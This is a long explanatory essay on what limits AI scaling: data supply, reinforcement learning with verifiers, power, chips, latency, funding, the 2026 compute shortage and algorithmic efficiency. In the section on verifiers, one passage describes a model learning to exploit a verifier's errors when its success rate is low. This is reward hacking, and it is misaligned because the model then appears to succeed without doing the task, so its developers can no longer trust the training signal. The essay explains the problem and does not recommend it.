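To train on pictures, developers use an encoder, a program that turns an image into a short sequence of tokens from a fixed list of visual patterns. The model can then learn to predict these tokens as it does text tokens. Meta's Chameleon uses 1,024 tokens for each image, while an efficient encoder can use just 32, which Epoch AI counts as equal to about 22 text tokens.

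In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It counted a second of video as one image:

20 trillion × 22 = 440 trillion tokens

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. Audio might add 50 to 100 trillion, and images and video, at 22 tokens per image or second of video, might bring the total to around 1,000 trillion, twice the text alone. Epoch AI wrote that other media could plausibly triple the supply, on the view that images and video might each contribute as much as text, but that would take about 50 tokens per image or second of video. Doubling the data would postpone a shortage by about a year, and tripling it would postpone one by 19 months.

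Even this estimate assumes that a token of video teaches a model as much as a token of text. Training on video clearly helps a model understand video, and speech can be transcribed into more text. But Epoch AI found little research on whether training on pictures improves a model's language or reasoning, so the estimate is a better guide to how much material exists than to how much it would help.

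### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own training signal. The model attempts a task many times, and a program called a verifier scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If a model solves a maths problem in 10 of 100 attempts, it can learn from those ten, even if no human has ever written a solution. It learns nothing from a problem it never solves and little from one it always solves, so developers need a steady supply of harder problems as their models improve.

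Mathematics and code suit this method because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A verifier can compare a number with the known result, check a formal proof line by line or run a program against a set of tests. For tasks that take many steps, the developer also has to build an environment in which the model can act. The K2 team trained a separate copy of its largest model in each of five areas, including web search and office work, using environments such as an isolated computer, a search engine and a simulated customer. It then merged the five copies into one model.

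To train a model in these environments, developers have to pay for writing the tasks, building and testing the software around them, and the compute for the model's attempts. If an expert needed five hours at $100 an hour to prepare each task, 100,000 tasks would cost $50 million, about a tenth of the rental cost of Grok 4's final training run. Developers can reduce this cost by having models write tasks too, and the K2 team has published software for doing so. Compute for the attempts can be the larger expense. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as to train the program itself.

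A verifier also has to be very reliable when tasks are hard. Suppose it approves every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the model makes 1,000 attempts:

| Model's success rate | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 83% |

At the bottom of the table, the model mostly learns to exploit the verifier's errors. Formal proofs largely avoid this problem because they can be checked dependably, but there is no equally dependable test for an essay, a legal strategy or a business plan. Epoch AI expects models to be able to judge some of this work, since reviewing a paper is usually easier than writing one, but it also expects that gains may level off when the judging is imperfect.

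Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that AI is running out of reliable outside evidence that text is true, rather than of text itself. They also point out that real websites give agents outdated or inconsistent information. If each step of a purchase works 90% of the time, a six-step purchase succeeds only 53% of the time, however capable the agent is. A failed attempt may then teach the model to avoid a good plan. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which would benefit from their proposal to use commercial trading platforms as a source of better evidence, but their argument about errors holds regardless.

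### How far this has replaced text

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) find that reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks now plays a major role in training language models. The most striking recent results they list come from fields where a computer can check the work. In 2026 OpenAI's models constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs. AI also translated the 500,000 lines of code in Bun, a developer tool, into another programming language in under two weeks. These results are consistent with checkable tasks having become the main source of progress in mathematics and code, but they don't prove it, because the developers also used larger models and gave them more time to work on each problem.

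The K2 results distinguish the sources of progress more clearly. After pre-training, the largest model trained in four stages on a smaller, carefully chosen set of long documents, reasoning, code and records of agents at work. Between the first and last stages, its score rose from 81% to 93% on a mathematics competition and from 71% to 85% on difficult science questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 89.1% to 89.5%. Similarly, in the Pleias experiment, removing the worked reasoning from the training text lowered the model's score on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0% but left its recall of facts almost unchanged.

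Reasoning data and practice therefore improve how a model uses what it knows, while most of the knowledge still comes from pre-training on text. Pre-training took most of the compute for K2's largest model, and reinforcement learning took less than five days. The leading companies may use far more reinforcement learning, but they don't publish how they divide compute between the two. Running out of new human text no longer looks like a serious obstacle for mathematics and code, but developers still have no good substitute for it as a source of broad knowledge of the world.

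### Where data is still scarce

Some languages and fields ran short of data long before the largest models did. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematical text and medical data as examples. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering a standard web collection leaves only around 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. That is close to the 200 million tokens in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so their methods could help small languages sooner than they help frontier models.

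Chip design has plenty of data, but most of it is private. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, contrast chip design with software, where anyone can download billions of lines of code along with bug reports and tests. Chip companies protect their designs with confidentiality agreements. The formats differ between suppliers, and the manufacturing processes the designs are made for soon change. Much of the reasoning behind a design exists only in engineers' heads. An AI developer can't collect this data from the web, but it could buy access to some of it or train a model using design software to check the model's work.

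In robotics and laboratory science, collecting data is slow because physical trials take time. A robot that needs one minute to try picking up an object can make at most 1,440 attempts a day, while a computer can run many simulated attempts at once. Simulation helps only to the extent that it matches reality, which has to be checked with physical measurements. Protein sequences and medical records are valuable in their own fields, but Epoch AI considers the supply too small to add much to general training data.

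Long tasks have a similar problem even when they are entirely digital. If a task takes a week and the model learns only from the final result, a 100-day training run has time for 14 rounds of feedback. An hour-long task would allow 2,400. Running thousands of copies at once provides more attempts in each round, but not more rounds. Developers can score intermediate steps if they have a reliable way to tell whether a half-finished project is going well.

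Chai and Xiong showed on a small scale what happens when data limits training. With half a billion unique tokens, they estimated from fitted curves that a model with 164 million parameters, trained for about five passes over the data, would give the best result, and any further compute made the model worse. A leading developer could test whether data is the limit in a particular field by training two models with equal compute, one on more unique data from that field. Outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs. If models kept improving in mathematics and code but stalled in chip design or robotics, and developers with spare chips were paying ever higher prices for private records and experiments, a shortage of data would be the likely cause.

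## Which limit is reached first

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI compared four limits on scaling by estimating the largest training run each would allow by 2030. The limits were power, chips, data and latency, which is a delay built into the training computation itself.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Compared with GPT-6 Astra's run |
|---|---|---|
| Power, several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 2,000 times |
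| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 100 to 5,000 times |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 60 to 200,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 3,000 to 100,000 times |

The researchers concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Runs would reach that size by then if they grew 4 times a year from the largest models of 2024. The researchers expected power to run short first, followed by chips. At the low end of the range for available power, the largest possible run would be a tenth of that size, and growth of 4 times a year would reach it in late 2028.

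They expected power to be the first limit, even though they thought it easier to expand than chip production. Many companies can build power plants, while chip factories need specialised workers and enormous investments. The estimate for data has the widest range because nobody knew how much a model could learn from pictures and video.

The study assumed that a training run would last two to nine months and that one developer could obtain only part of the available power or chips. It did not determine whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed for the cluster.

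### Why latency limits the size of a run

A language model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Training passes text forward through all the layers, then works back through them to calculate adjustments to the model. Many chips can share the arithmetic within a layer, but they must finish it before starting the next. Each step also takes a minimum time, called its latency, however many chips share the work.

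A standard layer has four multiplications of large tables of numbers, one after another. Epoch AI put the minimum time at 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each multiplication, plus 9.2 microseconds for the eight chips in a server to combine their results. Counting the pass forward and the pass back:

(4.5 + 9.2) × 4 × 2 ≈ 110 microseconds per layer

Developers spread this delay over more text by processing a large batch at once and adjusting the parameters once per batch. Beyond a certain batch size, though, extra text hardly improves the adjustment, so larger batches stop saving time. GPT-4's batches may have had about 60 million tokens. With batches of that size and 120 microseconds per layer, the largest model that could finish training in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters. By the Chinchilla rule it would need 14,000 trillion tokens, and the estimate implies about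 850 layers:

14,000 trillion ÷ 60 million ≈ 233 million batches

850 × 120 microseconds ≈ 0.102 seconds per batch

233 million × 0.102 seconds ≈ 24 million seconds ≈ 9 months

This run would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. In practice, a model this large would need many servers working together on each layer. Communication between them would raise the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lower the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger models may benefit from larger batches, which would raise the limit again. The range in the table allows for both effects.

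Latency is thus a distant limit, and chip designers are already pushing it back. One remedy in the study was to connect more chips closely. Its estimate started from groups of eight, while Nvidia's current racks connect 72.

### What has changed since 2024

The power estimate relied on forecasts that American data centre capacity would grow by 10% to 30% a year. AI capacity has grown much faster, and by the end of 2025 it was about halfway to the study's figure for 2030. Large sites are also on schedule. The study considered campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts likely by 2030, and Epoch AI now expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach almost 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, not counting cooling.

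Chip production has grown about as fast as the study assumed. In the study's model, TSMC's total wafer output was not a significant limit by 2030, but wafers are already scarce. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC has too little clean-room space for more machines, and the paper forecasts that the company will fall short of demand for two years. Packaging is becoming easier to get, partly because other companies can do some of it.

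The study left out synthetic text, which made its estimate of the data limit too low. But it also assumed only 20 tokens per parameter, which made the estimate too high for very sparse models. For those models, the bottom of its range falls to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

### Chips, power or money

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence for policymakers, considers it unlikely that a shortage of power or chips will stop the growth of training runs before 2030 if investment continues. It expects American power projects to support runs of around 10 gigawatts. It also reports that continuing the trend would require 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4 used, while chip supply could allow 100,000 times as much. It takes these figures from Epoch AI's 2024 study, so its agreement with that study is not independent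 confirmation.

The assessment's summary also mentions a 125-fold increase in training compute by 2030, while its main text projects a 3,000-fold increase if compute keeps growing fivefold each year. Starting from Grok 4's training run, the smaller increase would give 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the larger one 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is close to the top of the 2024 range for power.

Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in a March 2026 interview that chips will be the main limit, rather than American power. Building a data centre can take less than a year, but building a chip factory takes two to three. Taking more wafers from phone makers would help only a little. Chiam and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre phone wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. That equals 12% of Nvidia's expected AI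 chip output that year, and each extra chip would still need scarce memory.

By 2028 or 2029, Patel expects ASML's lithography machines to become the tightest constraint. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Together these have to pass through EUV machines about 2 million times:

75 wafers an hour × 90% of 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes per machine per year

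2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel uses a rounded figure of 3.5 ASML machines for each gigawatt of AI chips produced a year. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and may reach only slightly over 100 by 2030, because its suppliers depend on a small number of specialists and have not planned for faster growth. Including those already in use, the world would then have about 700 machines, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

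That ceiling is too high to limit growth soon. At Patel's price of about $50 billion per gigawatt, building 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion a year, roughly nine times what analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend in 2030. Even if only half of the machines' time went to AI, money would run out first. The current shortage of factory space is better evidence for his view that chips are the limit.

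Patel agrees with Epoch AI that AI companies can afford expensive alternatives to grid power. He counts at least 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, including ship engines. But he regards labour as a serious constraint. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, needed about 5,000 workers at its peak, so building 100 gigawatts at once in the same way would take more than 400,000. Prefabricated sections from Asian factories could reduce that number.

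Gillett and Osmonbekov instead see the grid as the main obstacle. Their evidence on long waits doesn't contradict Patel's argument about cost, since an AI company can afford to avoid the grid. But his estimate that the alternatives could supply hundreds of gigawatts rests largely on orders for equipment that manufacturers still have to deliver. PJM's shortfall shows that a region can run out of capacity while the chips for its data centres are still on order.

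*Slowdown After 2028* treats money as the main limit, arguing that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, which is compatible with a shortage of money a few years later.

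The cost of the projected run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP supports the concern about money. At 40% of theoretical speed, the run would take about 140 billion H100 hours, which would cost $280 billion at $2 an hour. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, the cost would fall to about $70 billion by early 2030, when training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if they grew 5 times a year from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's total compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, and its final runs have used only about a tenth of its research computing. A developer could pay for the run only by greatly increasing its revenue or cutting back its other research.

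### Why larger clusters take longer to build

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that compute will grow more slowly even without an absolute shortage. Investors don't know how profitable a much larger cluster would be, so they prefer to increase spending in steps and see how one generation of models sells before paying for the next. Each step also takes longer than the one before, because it requires work further back in the supply chain.

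| Value of a developer's compute | What it has to arrange | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Adding machines to a chip factory | 2 years |
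| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho expect a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 rather than 2030 because each tenfold increase adds about a year on average. They started from OpenAI's compute in 2025, which was worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster by only about two years. Their delay is about five years because they let the delays accumulate as the cluster grows.

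Developers can shorten some of these waits. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has all the money. Investors may also find ways to judge a model's commercial value before its release. Edelman and Ho accept that the effect could be half as large as they estimated, but still expect a slowdown.

They thought it would affect a developer's total compute first. Training runs could keep growing 5 times a year for another year or two if developers devoted a larger share of their chips to training. So far, the public figures suggest the opposite, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute has grown much faster than the largest known training run. Higher chip rents and missing data may explain part of the difference, but longer lead times have not yet slowed total spending.

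Their argument will soon face a harder test. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute bill for 2026 already implies data centres worth about $400 billion. Edelman and Ho expected AI to need new chip factories at $300 billion, and TSMC's lack of clean-room space fits that prediction.

### How long a run can usefully last

The limit of about nine months on useful training runs follows from how fast methods and chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that methods become 3 times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. Each month of training is therefore worth about 4 times as much if the run starts a year later, and the best length is:

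1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years ≈ 8.6 months

With these rates, a 12-month run achieves no more than a 6-month run that ends on the same day, but occupies the chips for twice as long. Uncertainty about the rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The length of leading training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020.

If training compute grows 5 times a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth will slow to about 3.6 times a year when runs stop lengthening, unless developers add chips faster. A 100-day run could become only about 2.6 times as long, which would supply little of the roughly 210-fold increase from GPT-6 Astra to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

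### How fast the largest sites are growing

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single data centre had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record went from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to a projected 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in July 2026. The estimate is based on only ten past records, with considerable uncertainty about each, so the data would fit growth by a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 a year.

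Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth should then return to roughly the earlier trend, with Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

The pause doesn't have to hold back training runs. At 40% of theoretical speed, all of Colossus 2 could complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about 25 days, and one ten times as large in less than nine months. The size of the largest sites therefore doesn't explain why the record for training compute has grown so slowly. One reason could be that developers need their chips for experiments and customers. Colossus 2, for example, also serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. A site's chips may also be split into separate clusters, in which case its total capacity overstates what one run could use.

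### One run or the whole industry

A developer can make one training run larger by giving it chips that were doing other work. The leading developers can also buy or rent a larger share of the world's AI compute, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The supply is widely spread, with 13 large American sites together holding only about 15% of the total in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's database of data centres.

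The industry as a whole has no such reserve, so any extra chips it needs to serve customers have to be manufactured. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Wafers and memory are therefore the tightest limits on total capacity now. Cost and the supply of suitable text are likely to matter more for a single training run in 2030. Chips should be less of a problem for such a run. At 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 8.6 months, it would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, and one company could have nearly three times that many even if Nvidia's output stopped growing after 2028.

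The order could also change before 2030. TSMC and the memory makers plan to open new factories in 2027 and 2028, while turbines ordered now may not arrive until 2031. If chip production catches up with demand before power supply does, American developers could again have more chips than they can power, particularly in regions like PJM's.

### The United States and China

China is better supplied with electricity than with chips. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia, where power is cheap, would have a capacity of about one gigawatt, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Filling the site at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data centre would take about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output in 2026.

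Horinger's computing equipment needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's figures. Colossus 2 needs less than 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's estimate that it had about 950 megawatts of power in September 2026.

Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei now, but Epoch AI expects chip performance to become a greater problem by 2028. Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory should shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times.

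The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also predicts that China's shortage will get worse, because demand is growing so quickly. It claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated, because by Epoch AI's estimates a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output.

### The limits side by side

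The table compares how quickly each supply can grow, what developers can use instead, and how scarce it is at the end of 2026. It describes the industry outside China.

| Limit | Time needed to expand | Substitutes | Evidence of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 3 years for a large plant; a median of 5 years from grid request to operation | Gas engines, fuel cells, solar power with batteries, lower use at peak hours | PJM is 6.8 gigawatts short of its reliability requirement; GE Vernova is taking turbine reservations for 2031 |
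| Logic wafers | About 2 years at an existing site, 4 to 5 for a new factory | Wafers from phone makers, older manufacturing processes | TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 2 years to build a factory | Less memory per chip, capacity from ordinary memory | SK Hynix can supply less than half of what customers want |
| EUV machines | 12 to 18 months for delivery; ASML's output grows by about 10 machines a year | Older lithography, which makes less efficient chips | None yet, because factories lack room for more machines |
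| Human-written text | The indexed web grows by 0 to 10% a year | Repetition, synthetic text, tasks with checkable answers | Published training sets have stopped growing, but the leading developers don't disclose theirs |
| Length of a run | Little benefit beyond about 9 months | More chips | No known run has reached the limit |
| Latency | New designs for racks and networks | Larger batches, models with fewer layers | None; the limit is at least 3,000 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's run |
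| Money | Months, while investors are willing | Guarantees from suppliers, sales of shares | Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter |

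## How much a shortage of computing power slows AI progress

AI developers divide their chips between serving customers and improving their models, and in 2026 several of them had too few for both. A chip shortage slows progress less than proportionally, because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute and AI systems now do part of the research. But finding those methods and running those systems also take compute.

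### The shortage of 2026

In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude complained that they used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their limits faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions, and it had already lowered a default setting for the model's thinking. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million a week.

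Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, told the magazine that flat-rate subscriptions work badly for AI. Heavy users of an ordinary internet service cost the provider little more than light users, but someone who uses AI ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve. If ten times as many people each use it ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times the compute. Providers can respond by raising prices, limiting use or sending easy questions to a smaller model. Heim thinks they currently prefer limits to higher prices.

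The limits lasted into the autumn. In October, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of these limits were plan allowances, which providers may also set to sell more expensive plans, so the survey probably overstates the shortage of chips.

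The shortage showed signs of easing by the end of November. In the newsletter post *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, the commentator Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic was returning rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Anthropic may have returned the chips because cheaper capacity arrived, not because demand fell, since it pays much more for short-term rentals than under its long contracts. The rent cut of almost 30% is stronger evidence, but it comes from only one chip owner.

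### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the supply of tokens with demand in May. It calculated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, and the chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast this goes. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again. Kimi's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes per second:

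500 GB ÷ 576,000 GB per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds per token

An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore needs at least 0.87 seconds of reading, even for a single user. But one reading can serve many users at once. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, every user adds 0.5 milliseconds of reading and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, and the chips can do both simultaneously. With 100 users, the reading takes 0.92 seconds and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, reading and arithmetic both take 1.3 seconds, and output reaches 667,000 tokens per second. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic is the limit, so adding users makes everyone wait longer without increasing output.

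Real racks are slower, so Epoch AI corrected its model using 111 test runs of Kimi's predecessor, which has the same design. It also allowed for a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. These changes brought the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second per rack. At that rate, the 48,000 racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, the total falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million.

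The researchers expect this capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. The arithmetic speed of the world's chips grows at that rate, while their memory speed grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, and in the long run the slower of the two limits how fast capacity can grow.

Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year. The research firm Exponential View estimates that the total for all providers has grown by the same factor, to about 5 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI also estimated demand by extrapolating from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of tokens a day. If all the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as intensively as these employees, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With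 very long inputs, the chips could supply only an eighth of the 4 billion.

Epoch AI's figures show that the world had plenty of chips for the demand of the time, although Epoch AI itself concluded that a shortage was near or had already begun. The 5 billion tokens per second probably include input. At 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, only about 560 million are output, and the chips could produce 36 times as many. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, it would take more than three years to use up that margin. Serving a model that needs four times as much computing power, which is roughly Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5.5, would reduce this to about two years. The margin is also smaller because many of the chips do research instead of serving users. The rationing of 2026 therefore fits a worldwide shortage less well than shortages at particular companies, whose customers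 arrived faster than the capacity they had ordered.

Counting tokens also exaggerates the growth in demand for compute. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers a marketplace where customers can use models from dozens of developers. Between early January and late November, the number of tokens customers paid for grew 52-fold, but their spending grew only 8.4-fold. Agents account for much of the difference. In October the average request from an agent had 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's request, because an agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. The provider can store its calculations for text the model has already processed, so a repeated token costs about an eighth as much as a new input token. Customers also moved to cheaper models, with open ones handling 73% of tokens by mid-November, up from 31% a year earlier.

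Spending on OpenRouter grew more than eightfold in less than a year, faster than the supply of chips, although part of this growth probably came from customers who previously used other services. Since early October, spending on the platform has grown more slowly than the number of tokens, perhaps because companies have begun to control their AI costs.

Supply also looks better than Epoch AI expected in May. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times over the past year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If demand does grow 10 times a year, it still outgrows this capacity by a factor of 2.2 a year.

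### Dividing the chips between users, experiments and training

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Heim mentions reports that research took around 60%. By Epoch's estimate, if final training runs used a tenth of research compute, as in 2024, about 50 of every 100 chips served users, 45 ran experiments and 5 trained the models OpenAI released.

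With such a split, a shortage doesn't immediately limit the largest training runs. Moving 5 of the 45 chips used for experiments to the final run would double that run's compute and cut the compute for experiments by only 11%. Taking chips from users would cost a developer more, because users pay for much of the compute.

People use AI mostly while they are awake, so the chips that serve them can also run experiments when demand is low. If the 50 chips that serve users were idle half the time, experiments could gain the equivalent of 25 more chips. This works for small jobs that can stop and restart, but not for one that needs thousands of chips working together for weeks.

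AI agents that do research have become another large user of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share. If it started at 0.1%, it would have reached 10%, as much as final training runs used in 2024. Compute that runs these agents isn't available for the experiments they design.

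### How long a lab can outgrow the industry

The leading labs have expanded faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 390,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It more than quadrupled in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled, to what Epoch AI estimates was about 16 million H100-equivalents.

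| Lab | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 4% |

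The five labs together had about 38% of the total. The rest of the world's chips serve smaller AI developers, open models, scientific work and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. The estimate assumes that owners need three months to install new chips. If they need six, only 12 million chips were running and each lab's share is a third larger.

Suppose a lab has 12% of the world's compute and grows 5 times a year while the total grows 3.4 times. Its share then grows by almost half each year:

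5 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 1.47

12% × 1.47³ ≈ 38%

The lab would reach 40% in a little over three years, and after five and a half it would need every AI chip in the world. Several labs growing this way would together reach these limits sooner. The world total may grow more slowly than 3.4-fold a year. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps growing only 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total must eventually slow to the same rate. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year from the start, the lab would reach 40% in less than two years.

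OpenAI already seems to expect slower growth. The power capacity of its data centres roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow by a factor of 2.5 each year.

Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs can't increase their share any further, growth of 4 times a year would require the industry's spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If that proves impossible, researchers could still train new models on the chips they have.

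### Effective compute

Better methods can partly make up for slower growth in compute. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given capability than at some starting date. If it triples, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model as good as one that used to take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

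Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much of the improvement in models came from additional compute and attribute the rest to better methods. The results depend heavily on what they count. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that efficiency in pre-training grows by a factor of 3 a year. For training as a whole, including post-training, Parker Whitfill and others arrived at a factor of 3.5 in 2025, and Ho at a factor of 10 in 2026. In a narrower comparison, the compute needed to match the pre-training loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

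The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress from better methods has come from better data. Filtering web text probably gives developers only a one-time gain, but they can keep building new practice tasks.

Recent models provide a rough check. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the score should rise by 17.6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 152 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is a gain of 22 points in 15 months, or 17.6 a year.

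The match is surprisingly exact, but training compute probably didn't grow 5 times a year. The compute used in the largest known training run less than doubled in the fourteen months before September 2026. If compute for the leading models grew at that pace, other improvements must have multiplied effective compute by about 9 a year, close to Ho's estimate of 10. Larger, undisclosed training runs could also explain the gain.

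### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). By their estimate, as Cunningham and colleagues report it, pre-training efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over seven years, these rates compound to 600-fold and 17-fold improvements, so a developer that had kept its runs small would have missed most of the gain.

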